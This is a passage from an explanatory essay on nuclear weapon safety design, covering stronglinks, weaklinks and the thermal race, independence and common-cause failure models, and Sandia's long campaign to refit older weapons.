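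All these calculations assume that an accident would have to produce the pattern without a stored copy. If a computer aboard the aircraft held a copy, one fault might release the whole sequence. The equipment between the operator's input device and the stronglink must therefore store no part of the pattern and must pass on one event at a time. To check this, Mueller and colleagues suggest asking what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Anything between the input device and the stronglink that would need changing contains information about the pattern that it should not have. Crews also train with a deliberately regular sequence, because complex equipment might capture a real one and still hold it when a live weapon is connected.

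The unique signal's pattern is usually unclassified. Unlike a password, it does not need to be secret, because the signal guards against accidents, and disclosing the pattern does not make a fire more likely to produce it. Security and use control are meant to prevent unauthorised people from using a weapon.

### The weaklink

A stronglink keeps energy out for as long as it survives, and a weaklink is meant to keep the weapon safe after that. By Donnell's definition, engineers must be able to predict the weaklink's permanent failure from the "first principles of physics and chemistry". He means inherent characteristics of a material, such as its melting temperature, electrical conductivity or tensile strength.

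Designers rely on such properties because they do not depend on how the accident happens. A material with a low melting point melts when it gets hot enough, whether the heat comes from jet fuel or a burning lorry, and whether or not the weapon has power. Engineers can measure the melting point in a laboratory and check that the factory has used the right material. They could not measure or check in advance the path that a current would take through charred circuit boards.

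A weaklink is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and its material is chosen so that heat ruins the part itself. Capacitors, which store the electrical energy for the detonators, are common weaklinks for this reason. The burned boards had discredited a similar, older belief that solder would melt in a fire and disconnect the circuit. Melted solder might break one connection and make another, depending on where it ran.

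A weaklink's failure must also be permanent, because a component that recovered as it cooled after a fire could leave the weapon working with its barrier destroyed. The weaklink still has to work reliably in every normal environment, including the hottest, so it must fail at a temperature higher than any the weapon meets in ordinary service and well below the temperature at which a stronglink might fail.

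Wolfgang uses a fire sprinkler as an everyday comparison. A small tube holds back the water and has to give way early in a fire, long before the steel sprinkler head gets hot enough to malfunction. The tube is useful because it is the least heat-resistant part of the device.

### A power line and then a fire

Wolfgang shows the principles working together in an imaginary warhead, which he says does not represent any American design. An outer barrier surrounds the warhead, and signals from the missile enter through a single door. They first reach an ordinary internal safety switch, then two stronglinks, drawn as a combination lock and a padlock. The weaklink, drawn as an ice cream bar, is behind the locks. The warhead can detonate only if the signals pass all three switches and the weaklink is intact.

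During normal handling, storage and transport, all three switches are off. Wolfgang estimates that each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting a signal through prematurely, and counts on the three together to meet the one-in-a-billion limit in the Walske criteria. The weaklink adds no safety at this stage because it is still intact, as it must be for the weapon to work when needed.

Suppose the warhead is in a road accident and a power line falls on it. The crash has damaged the internal safety switch, and current bypasses it. That loss is acceptable because the designers never counted on that switch to survive an accident. The two stronglinks are still sound and keep the current away from the parts inside. But the weaklink has not failed, so the weapon could still function, and the stronglinks alone must keep the chance of a nuclear detonation within the limit for accidents, one in a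 million.

Next, fuel from the vehicle catches fire while the power line is still live. At first the stronglinks still protect the warhead. As they heat up, their reliability falls to a level that Wolfgang describes only as unknown but lower, and eventually both will fail. Long before then, the ice cream bar, which the warhead needs in order to detonate, has melted. The warhead therefore cannot detonate even if current from the power line eventually gets through both failed stronglinks.

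If the line falls before the fire takes hold, the stronglinks keep the current out. If it falls after the fire has burned for some time, the weaklink has already disabled the warhead. The warhead is dangerous when the stronglinks have failed and the weaklink has not. Wolfgang says the weaklink keeps the warhead within the one-in-a-million limit during the fire, but he does not calculate the probability. He relies on the claim that the weaklink always fails well before the stronglinks.

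### The thermal race

Engineers call this contest between weaklinks and stronglinks the thermal race. Wolfgang illustrates it by asking whether a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar melts faster in a fire. In Donnell's example, the weaklink is a capacitor that fails at 300°F (about 150°C), and the stronglink fails at 1,100°F (about 590°C). Between those temperatures, the weapon is both isolated and unable to work.

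The wide gap between the two failure temperatures allows for uneven heating. In this example, the stronglink would fail before the capacitor only if it reached 1,100°F while the capacitor was still below 300°F, a difference of more than 800°F (over 440°C) inside one weapon. Parts that touch could hardly differ by that much, but parts at opposite ends of a weapon might if a jet of flame struck only one end, so Donnell's example assumes a worst-case fire from one direction. Plummer and Greenwood say that weaklinks should ideally sit beside the stronglinks so that both are exposed to the same conditions.

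A less severe accident can therefore be more dangerous than a more severe one, as Donnell also remarks of accidents in general. A huge fire that engulfs the whole weapon will quickly destroy the capacitor, but a smaller flame that heats only the stronglink may leave the capacitor working.

The first generation of stronglinks did not fully meet this test, because the capacitor was not always close enough to the stronglink to rule out problems from a local hot spot. Plummer and Greenwood report this as a design weakness and do not say that it affected any accident.

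One second-generation design nearly removed the problem of distance between stronglink and weaklink. To deal with accidents that expose the detonator cables, Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of American weapons, put a stronglink at the detonator. In its safe position, this stronglink held a small pellet of explosive out of line, so that the detonator could not set off the main charge. The pellet was also the thermal weaklink, the part that had to fail first. Because it was inside the stronglink, a fire could hardly heat one without the other.

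High voltage could also defeat early stronglinks. They worked by holding electrical contacts apart, and a strong enough surge could jump the gap while the weaklink capacitor was still cool and working. Engineers responded with magnetic stronglinks, which pass energy as a magnetic field and only when moving parts complete the path. While those parts are out of place, no substantial energy can cross, even in extreme conditions. Better isolation was the only remedy for this weakness, because inoperability helps only in accidents that destroy the weaklink.

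Analysts now study the probability that a system's stronglinks will fail before its weaklinks disable it, as Pilch and Sallaberry do in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*. A link may not fail as soon as it reaches its failure temperature, so some of these calculations include a delay that depends on how hot the link is. The outcome then depends on how fast each link heats up as well as on the gap between their failure temperatures.

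Brooks, Darby and Helton, in *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/Strong Link Systems*, calculate the margin of victory for a system with one weaklink and two stronglinks. This margin is the time at which the stronglinks' failure could make the system unsafe minus the time at which the weaklink's failure could make it safe. A positive margin means that the weaklink fails in time to keep the system safe. They also calculate margins in temperature. They use evidence theory, which gives a lower and an upper bound on a probability when too little is known to support a single number.

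Stevens's department had agreed by 1970 not to assign probabilities in its safety analyses. This work may resemble the earlier practice, but it addresses a much narrower question. Analysts compare the failure of a few parts that engineers chose for their predictable behaviour and can heat in a laboratory, rather than estimating what an entire burning weapon would do. Still, the existence of these calculations is a reason to treat "the weaklink fails first" as a claim that needs evidence for each design. Wolfgang himself says that the weaklink must fail first in every weapon.

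Brewer also distinguishes an ideal from the safety that Sandia asserts for an actual weapon. In the ideal, physics guarantees that isolation fails only after the weapon can no longer work, whatever the level of stress. Sandia's assertion can include specific exceptions, and it reflects compromises with security, reliability, money and time.

### Passive and active safety

Stronglinks and weaklinks both work without anything having to detect the accident. Brewer divides safety features into inherent, passive and active ones according to how much has to happen for them to work. An inherent feature removes the hazard through the choice of material or design, so no change can make the system unsafe. A bomb without its capsule was inherently safe in this sense. A passive feature needs no outside power, signal or force, and does not have to detect danger and then respond. Brewer's example is the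 harness in a racing car, which is already holding the driver when the car crashes. An airbag is active, because it must sense the crash and then inflate in time. An airliner's engines are also active, because they must keep running during flight to keep the passengers safe.

Sandia prefers inherent and passive features and uses active ones only where the others are inadequate. An active feature can fail because its sensor misses the accident, the power is out, or the response comes too late, and a crash makes all of these more likely. In a later briefing, Brewer summarizes active safety as "Do Something!" and passive safety as "Do Nothing!"

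Weaklinks do not fit the briefing's definition of a passive feature very well. The briefing defines a passive feature as one that is safe from the outset and never has to change, but a weaklink starts out in working order and makes the weapon safe only by changing. Brewer's 2014 definition is more useful here because it depends on whether the feature has to sense danger and then act. A weaklink does neither, since the heat that threatens the barrier also melts the weaklink, and the accident itself provides the energy for the safeguard.

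A stronglink is passive in a different way. It has a motor and a discriminator, but the weapon needs them only for authorised use. If they lose power or jam, the barrier stays shut. The "never" half of the requirement depends on these parts staying inactive, and they operate only to meet the "always" half.

Passive features also have to be fail-safe, meaning that they end up in a safe state when they break. A switch that protects simply by staying open would be passive, but it would not be fail-safe if a hard blow could knock it closed. Weaver describes a stronglink as a mechanical switch that remains in its safe state even when an accident damages it beyond use.

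Brewer notes that passive features can still suffer mechanical or structural failure, and that people can deliberately interfere with them. They are also hard to check. Donnell points out that proving a finished part would meet its requirements in an accident often destroys the part. For example, a weaklink melted in a test cannot be put back in the weapon. Engineers therefore test samples and strictly control materials and manufacture.

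Nuclear weapons suit this approach unusually well. Each is used at most once and spends nearly all its life switched off in storage, so a design that is safe when nothing happens is safe almost all the time. Brewer contrasts them with a commercial airliner, which must take off, fly and land repeatedly. Such a system must rely more on active safety features, because switching everything off in flight would not make it safe.

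## Independence and common-cause failure

Wolfgang multiplies the failure probabilities of three switches, 1 in 1,000 each, to reach the limit of one in a billion. This calculation is valid only if the switches fail independently. Weaver calls independence the fourth "I" of Sandia's approach, after isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Engineers cannot establish independence by examining one safeguard at a time, because it is a relation between safeguards.

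### What independence means

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Write P(B | A) for the probability that safeguard B fails given that safeguard A has failed. The failures are independent if

P(B | A) = P(B).

The probability that two safeguards both fail is P(A) × P(B | A), where A is the failure of the first and B is the failure of the second. If the failures are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B), so an engineer can multiply the two separate figures. Suppose that each of two switches fails in 1 accident in 1,000. If they are independent, both fail in 1 accident in a million. If the second fails in half of the accidents in which the first does, both fail in 1 accident in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. An engineer who tested either switch alone would get 1 in 1,000 whether or not the failures were independent.

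Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, gives the same definition and warns against confusing independent events with mutually exclusive ones. If two failures are mutually exclusive, one rules out the other, so they are strongly dependent, though a designer would welcome that dependence. He also observes that the usual textbook examples, such as dice and well-shuffled cards, have fixed rules, which accidents lack.

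In 2014 Brewer proposed defining two states as independent if learning that one has occurred gives an observer no information about how likely the other is. Under this definition, two failures can be dependent even if neither causes the other. Two switches at opposite ends of a weapon may have no effect on each other, but if one has failed in a fire, the fire is probably severe, so the other is more likely to have failed too.

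A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more safeguards fail. Brewer reserves the term "common-mode failure" for cases where the parts also fail in a similar way. If a maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open, the failure is common-mode. If lightning shorts one part, melts another and drives a third into an unsafe position, the parts fail from the same cause but in different ways. Building two parts differently may therefore keep them from failing in the same way, but they could still fail in the same accident.

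### Redundancy, diversity and separation

Designers can build redundancy, diversity and physical separation into a system, and inspectors can see them. Redundancy means having more than one safeguard for the same job. Diversity means that those safeguards differ, for instance in design, material or physical principle. Separation puts distance or a barrier between them. All three can make safeguards more independent, but none of them guarantees independence.

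Redundancy works well against random wear, because a spare part can take over when another breaks, but much less well against design faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that identical copies of a component contain identical design faults, so a demand that triggers a fault in one triggers it in all. If components failed independently, engineers could build an arbitrarily reliable system out of arbitrarily unreliable parts. Littlewood et al. regard this as largely a mathematical curiosity, since complete independence rarely if ever occurs.

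Identical copies still give some protection against design faults. One family of fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. The system survived 82 per cent of the failures caused by software, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular internal state, and the two machines were seldom in the same state.

Diversity, the use of different designs for the same function, guards against a shared design fault. An aircraft may carry instruments that estimate its speed from different physical principles, so that an error in one method does not affect the other. But a fire can destroy two switches of different designs. Physically separating the switches helps if the fire is local, though it does not protect against a mistake in a specification that both design teams received.

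Designers want a weapon's two stronglinks to have as little in common as possible. But they want a stronglink and its weaklink to depend closely on the same conditions, so they prefer to put those two side by side.

### Why two safeguards at 1 in 1,000

The Walske criteria limit the chance of a detonation but don't mention independence, which engineers adopted as a practical way to meet those limits. According to Wolfgang, a device with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failure is much more difficult and expensive to build than one with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and almost impossible to verify. Verification would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factory would ever make for the weapons.

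If a device fails with probability q, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that q is no worse than 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, one in a million would take about 4.6 million tests. Engineers completed 46,000 tests on the software-based system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. Unlike a software test, heating a stronglink to destruction uses up the device, so even 4,600 such tests would be a great many. The claim that a stronglink fails no more than 1 time in 1,000 therefore has to rest partly on engineering argument.

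Sandia's design requirements, as Donnell lists them, call for at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the multiplication reproduces the two Walske limits. For an accident, in which designers count on only two of the subsystems, it gives

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶,

and for everyday conditions, in which all three are working,

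10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

Brewer considers this division among independent elements the only way to assert with confidence that a weapon meets such strict limits. However, it requires fewer tests only because the elements are assumed to be independent. To confirm by experiment that two stronglinks fail together no more than once in a million accidents, engineers would have to test the pair as many times as a single one-in-a-million device. In his 2009 presentation, Brewer calls the method "mathematically expedient" and says it requires great confidence in the independence achieved. Weaver adds that true independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

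### How Sandia sought independence

Plummer and Greenwood explain that designers use different types of mechanism for a weapon's two stronglinks to prevent both from failing in the same way. The two also need different signals, because an accident that happened to produce a shared pattern could open both at once. The first generation paired a "trajectory" stronglink with an "intent" stronglink.

Brewer lists other ways to make the subsystems differ. Designers can use different materials, kinds of energy or geometry, or mount similar parts in different orientations so that a blow from one direction does not affect both in the same way. They can also assign the subsystems to different design teams and have separate reviewers look for anything the designs have in common.

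Brewer later grouped such measures by function, time and physical isolation. In Brewer's example of timing, one subsystem has an interlock that a thick fluid slows down, so it takes ten seconds to operate. The other has a spring-loaded pin that locks again unless it operates within 300 milliseconds, and the slow interlock has to operate first. A brief jolt would end long before the slow interlock had moved, and a long, steady push would be too slow for the fast one.

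The signals are a further problem because both patterns must come from the same crew and pass through the same aircraft or missile. In his 2009 presentation, Brewer asks whether two people should enter one pattern each, one person could enter both, or equipment could generate most of the information from a short input. Equipment able to generate both patterns, though convenient, could become a common cause of failure for both stronglinks. Brewer requires at least two distinct human actions and recommends sending the two patterns as far apart in time as practical.

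Sandia did not achieve full independence in every weapon. Plummer and Greenwood say it is desirable for the two stronglinks to differ in how energy passes through them and in the weaklinks that back them up, as well as in mechanism. They concede that this is "not always done", because space is limited and different weaklinks that are acceptable are hard to find. Few parts of a weapon are likely to meet all the conditions for a weaklink.

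They do not estimate how much the compromise reduces protection. The effect is clearest in a fire, which is a common cause of failure for both stronglinks. Once both are hot enough to be unreliable, multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 is no longer valid, and if they share a weaklink, safety depends on that one part. Wolfgang relies on a single weaklink for the whole one-in-a-million assurance at this stage, although he also says that a system with such a low probability of failure is almost impossible to verify. The two statements are compatible only if the case for the weaklink rests on physics rather than a count of successful tests.

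### What a small shared cause does

A simple calculation from reliability engineering, the beta-factor model, suggests that incomplete independence is more than a minor defect. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear power industry led the development of such methods, and the first guideline dates to a 1975 reactor safety study.

Suppose that each of two safeguards fails with probability q, and that a fraction β of those failures come from a cause that makes both fail. The shared cause then defeats both with probability βq. The remaining failures of each safeguard have probability (1 − β)q, and these coincide only by chance. If one ignores the negligible overlap between the two cases, the probability that both safeguards fail is

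βq + ((1 − β)q)².

Suppose each safeguard fails with probability q = 1 in 1,000, and a fraction β = 1 in 100 of those failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause then makes both safeguards fail with probability 0.00001, and independent failures coincide with probability of about 0.00000098. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the target of one in a million, even though 99 per cent of each safeguard's failures are independent of the other safeguard. The shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of the joint failures.

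| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both safeguards fail | Multiple of the one-in-a-million target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in a million | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 in a million | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million | 101 |
| 1 (all failures) | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 |

The shared cause accounts for most joint failures once β exceeds q. The more reliable the safeguards are, therefore, the more nearly independent they must be to provide the full benefit of having two. If engineers made each safeguard ten times less likely to fail while β stayed at 1 in 100, the chance of a joint failure would fall only about elevenfold, to one in a million, compared with a hundredfold under full independence. Adding a third safeguard with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to the original two would hardly help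 if the shared cause affected it too. The chance of all three failing together would still be about 1 in 100,000, compared with one in a billion if they were independent.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes the model as the most basic one available. The model assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail. PTC's version also leaves out the second term, the probability of several independent failures, which lowers the answer in the example above by about a tenth. The all-or-nothing assumption can matter much more with larger groups, since a flood might disable only two pumps out of four.

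The results also depend on which components an analyst groups together. The US nuclear power regulator, the NRC, describes such a group as components with a high potential to fail from a common cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It acknowledges that uncertainties in this modelling can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. The figure of 1 in 100 used here is an illustration, not an estimate for any weapon. Whatever the exact figure, improvements that don't address the shared cause cannot reduce the risk below βq.

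### Programs written separately that fail together

In the beta-factor model, safeguards fail together because a single event causes both to fail. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures can be dependent without any such event. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system chooses its output by a vote among the programs' results. Many engineers had hoped that the programs would fail independently if the teams did not communicate.

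Eckhardt and Lee start from all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. An easy input has a value of θ near zero, and a hard input has a higher one. If two teams work entirely separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on a particular input is θ(x) × θ(x), just as independence requires. But users do not know in advance which input will arrive, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. In standard notation, where E is the average and Var is the variance,

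E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

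Suppose that a tenth of programs fail on each of the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. The chance that one program fails is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The chance that two programs both fail is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the programs failed independently, both would fail together one time in a million. The joint failure rate is a hundred times higher, although the teams never spoke, copied nothing and made their mistakes separately. Littlewood and colleagues explain that when the first program fails, the input is probably a difficult one. In this example it is certain to be difficult, and the chance that the second program fails rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The beta-factor model gives the same result if β is set at about 10 per cent.

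Eckhardt and Lee emphasise that a low failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently, because independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread across the inputs. They considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, where about 99 per cent of inputs never cause a failure in any program. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in the model this takes seventeen programs. Redundancy is still worth having, since five programs fail about a hundred times less often than one, but with independent failures the improvement would be more than 100,000 times.

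Voting can even reduce reliability, because if more than half of all programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to produce a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee describe a case in which 60 per cent of programs fail on a small set of inputs and no program fails elsewhere, so a single program is, on average, more reliable than any vote. They thought this case highly unlikely. All their distributions were hypothetical because little data existed at the time. In a later experiment (1986), Knight and Leveson found more joint failures among programs written by students than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same among programs written by AI.

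The theorem concerns averages over many possible programs. Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. But nobody can count on that in advance, so separate development alone does not justify multiplying two failure rates.

### Deliberately different methods

The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model all draw on the same population of possible programs, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if managers make the teams work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or different methods of testing. An input that is hard for programmers using method A may then be easy for those using method B. The average chance of a joint failure becomes

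E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. A variance cannot be negative but a covariance can, so it is theoretically possible for two programs to do better than independence.

In the earlier example, suppose that each method has its own hard 1 per cent of inputs, and that a tenth of the programs written with that method fail on each of them. If the two sets of hard inputs are identical, both programs fail on 1 input in 10,000, as before. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the figure is 1 in 20,000. It falls to one in a million, as independence predicts, only if they share no more than 1 per cent. If they share none, the two programs never fail together. Using different methods can therefore help, but a pair of programs can fail together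 much less often than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts and still do so far more often than independent programs would.

In a 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller had earlier calculated a negative correlation from the data of one experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues called that case rather contrived. They also warned against choosing methods only because they differ. If method B is very unlike method A but produces much worse programs, a pair made with A and B may fail together more often than two programs made with A. However, two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses may produce a better pair than the two best methods available.

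Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used deliberately different software versions in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. Such a mistake would be a common cause of failure for every version, so separating the teams to make the programs independent could have made them more likely to fail together.

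The same reasoning applies to hardware, and Littlewood and colleagues cite work that extends both models to systems without software. For two stronglinks, the inputs are accidents, and a severe fire is hard for both to withstand. If the stronglinks use different mechanisms, other accidents may be hard for only one of them. According to Plummer and Greenwood, two weapons paired an electrical-contact stronglink with the detonator stronglink. A high-voltage surge that jumped the gap between the contacts would not by itself move the detonator stronglink's explosive pellet into line.

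### Judging independence without data

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure how far software versions depend on each other, not assume a value. Weapons engineers can rarely measure dependence, because they have almost no data on safety subsystems failing together in real accidents. Brewer accepts that the formal definition of independence gives little help here. He quotes a statistics textbook's point that anyone who declares events independent on grounds other than this definition is making a subjective judgement.

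Brewer's remedy is to make engineers spell out the judgement. They should state a specific claim, for example that one subsystem's isolation features are independent of another's in a high-voltage environment, and list the differences in function, timing and physical isolation that support it. They should also argue the claim in reverse, by explaining why getting past one barrier would not help an accidental signal get past the other. As a further check, Brewer extends the question of what engineers would have to change for a new signal pattern. If they would have to modify both safety features, the two may share something they should not.

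This procedure can expose a dependence only if somebody thinks to look for it, so it cannot quantify one that everyone has missed. The beta-factor example shows that an overlooked dependence must be very small to be harmless. The figure of one in a million, obtained by multiplying two figures of 1 in 1,000, is therefore weaker evidence than either of them.

Brewer also says that people tend to overestimate the independence of redundant safeguards, especially when the safeguards involve people. Two inspectors with the same faulty training will miss the same defects. Someone who checks a colleague's work usually expects to find few errors, and Brewer considers the checker much more likely to make a mistake than the person who did the work. An extra safeguard can also encourage people to take more risks. Managers may speed up production after adding inspectors, and Brewer cites child-proof medicine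 bottles that led to more poisonings.

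## Independent review and the delay in refitting old weapons

Besides faulty training, a reviewer and the people under review may share a manager, a budget, a customer or a wish to see the project finished. Any of these can act as a common cause, leading the reviewer to let a flaw pass for the same reason the designer did. A reviewer is independent if their judgement does not depend on approval, money or information from the people whose work they review. Nobody can put a probability on this independence, but one can ask who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, what they may see, and what happens when they object.

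The last question proved the hardest for American nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s, Sandia had capable reviewers and devices that would fix the problem they had found, but weapons without those devices stayed on alert until 1990.

### Assessors outside the design line

Sandia's nuclear safety department began in 1968 with what Stevens calls "a degree of independence" from the organisations that developed weapons. It was part of the organisation run by vice president Jack Howard, who also oversaw weapon development. Stevens asked Howard for two years of funding and about six staff, whom he could approve by name. In return, the group would improve safety by orders of magnitude or disband. Stevens was never sure the bargain was real, but he held his staff to it. The department later judged other engineers' designs by principles it had helped to invent, so it had a stake in those principles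 even when it had none in a particular bomb.

The separation later became more formal. Brewer describes assessors who report directly to Sandia's executives and have their own funding, managers and performance appraisals. They can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety at any time from design to dismantlement. He advises them to be tactful, to have a thick skin, and never to question a designer's intent.

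In Brewer's outline, designers assert that a weapon is safe, assessors challenge the assertion, and Sandia then issues a "major assembly release", which can list limitations and exceptions. The designers cannot prove safety by testing, so they have to argue that the weapon is safe, and an assessor can object to a gap in the argument without showing that the weapon would detonate.

According to Plummer and Greenwood, the assessors list the ways in which a design departs from the safety principles, and a final evaluation goes to military and Department of Energy officials. The assessors do not give a pass mark, which a busy official could read while skipping the rest. Because they give a list, someone in authority has to accept each departure knowingly, though that person can also read the list and do nothing.

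Stan Spray, who led the assessment group, had no authority over designers and did not want any. He thought they listened to him because he was a colleague who reported to upper management rather than through the design line. He aimed to explain each problem so well that the project's engineers would no longer need him. This worked with new weapons, and from the mid-1970s on, most of them had the new safety devices.

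### Sixteen years of briefings

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and read all the known accident reports. Many of the accidents were new to him because he had lacked access to the information. He decided that every new design must have stronglinks, weaklinks and unique signals. No weapon could enter the stockpile until he signed its major assembly release, and he refused to sign for any new weapon without these features. The power to stop a release therefore belonged to a manager in the design organisation who agreed with the assessors, not to the assessors themselves.

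Peurifoy had no such power over weapons that the armed services already held. In February 1974 he and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, asked Sandia's management to support refitting or retiring them. Stevens remembered reactions ranging from indifference to direct opposition. Opponents said that a refit would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. A briefing to the Atomic Energy Commission in April achieved nothing. That autumn Fowler put the recommendation in a letter. Peurifoy later wrote that the letter caused an uproar in Washington "because plausible deniability had been destroyed". Officials responded mainly by asking for more studies.

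Starting in 1975, Spray and his colleagues showed their charred circuit boards to anyone who would look. Stevens estimated that by mid-1985 they had given about 245 briefings to 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside Sandia, and that the total audience had reached about 5,000 by 1990. In 1979 the Department of Defense agreed to schedule some refits, as long as the cost did not interfere with buying new weapons. Refitting of the Mark 28, a widely used bomb, began in 1984 and stopped a year later for lack of money. Meanwhile, Peurifoy had learned that the armed services had stopped telling him about accidents.

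The deadlock broke over the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that bombers carried. Fowler had listed it in 1974, but in 1988 about a thousand were still on aircraft on alert. That year Gordon Moe, a security consultant who had worked at Sandia and the White House, led a review for the Department of Energy that used the W69 as its example of poor management. Peurifoy had helped to recruit him. Moe's career did not depend on any of the agencies involved, and he wrote a scathing report. He recalled that "nothing much happened" after he briefed it around the Pentagon.

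In spring 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. Glenn raised the matter with the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, who had not heard of it. Watkins then raised it with the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. Congress held hearings in May 1990, and *The Washington Post* ran a series of articles. Cheney ordered the missiles off alert in June and made the order permanent in December. That month a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell reported to Congress that serious issues had "remained unattended for so many years".

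In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no stronglinks operated by a unique signal, and that their firing systems had no space for them.

Sandia's management, the civilian agency above it, and the Department of Defense all had the authority to act on Fowler's letter, but each had reasons to leave the weapons alone. The military was Sandia's customer, the civilian officials were reluctant to confront the military, and the services considered the weapons theirs. Appealing to a second or third body therefore helped less than it might seem. However, much of this account comes from Peurifoy and his allies, and many of the records are still classified, so their opponents may have had better reasons than the surviving quotations suggest.

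### The case against refitting

Some of those reasons are clear. The armed services were responsible for the "always" half of the requirement, and safety devices had already made some weapons unreliable. The batteries in early coded locks on nuclear weapons tended to run down without warning, and the weapons could then not be unlocked. The W-47, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, had a much worse problem. In the mid-1960s, a safety mechanism from the Livermore laboratory developed such extensive faults that there was "almost zero confidence" that the warhead would work. Livermore tried for four years to repair the mechanism and failed, and the Navy had to replace every warhead. Officers who remembered this had good reason to be suspicious when engineers proposed adding safety parts to weapons that worked.

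Accidents had also become rarer. Of the 32 on the official list, 31 happened before the end of 1968, and only one in the following 12 years. By the late 1980s the Air Force was arguing that it had improved its fire precautions and would retire the few remaining old weapons within months. The argument about fire precautions had some merit, but in September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles had caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the missiles did not burn because the wind blew the flames away from them. The argument about retirement was less convincing because Sandia's managers had also argued in 1974 that replacements were coming.

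The cost of refitting was substantial but not prohibitive. Peurifoy estimated it at roughly $100,000 per weapon, and the White House budget office estimated $360 million for the two most widely used Air Force bombs. By comparison, the Air Force was planning in 1979 to spend at least $10 billion to equip its B-52s with cruise missiles.

Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, makes a more general objection about cost. Greg Mello, of the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, argues that the aim should be an optimum level of weapon safety and not a maximum. He uses a calculation by Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel about fitting some 3,000 submarine warheads with insensitive explosive. They imagined the explosive in ten warheads going off upwind of Seattle and scattering plutonium, which would eventually cause about 1,000 deaths from cancer. If the chance of this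 is 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected toll is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 death per year.

The new explosive would cost about $1 billion, or by one estimate about $100 million per death avoided. That estimate implies around ten years of benefit. By comparison, cancer screening cost between $20,000 and $140,000 per life saved, and highway improvements cost between $30,000 and $300,000.

The result depends on an accident rate that Fetter and von Hippel assumed for the sake of argument, but even a rate a hundred times higher would leave the new explosive more expensive than those programmes. Mello also names cheaper precautions: the Navy had begun to load missiles and warheads into submarines separately, and the President had taken the bombers off alert. Building replacement warheads, by contrast, would expose factory workers to other hazards.

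None of this shows that Peurifoy was wrong in 1974. The calculation covers scattered plutonium, but his main concern was an accidental nuclear explosion. Mello thinks the stronglinks and weaklinks that Peurifoy campaigned for solved the part of that danger that came from the firing circuits. Mello also cites Peurifoy as an ally, because Peurifoy and Drell had advised against altering the nuclear parts of weapons that could no longer be tested. Adding another safeguard may be a poor use of money even if an earlier one was worth its price because it closed a large gap.

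### When more safeguards mean less safety

A safeguard can also do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons that apply well beyond guards.

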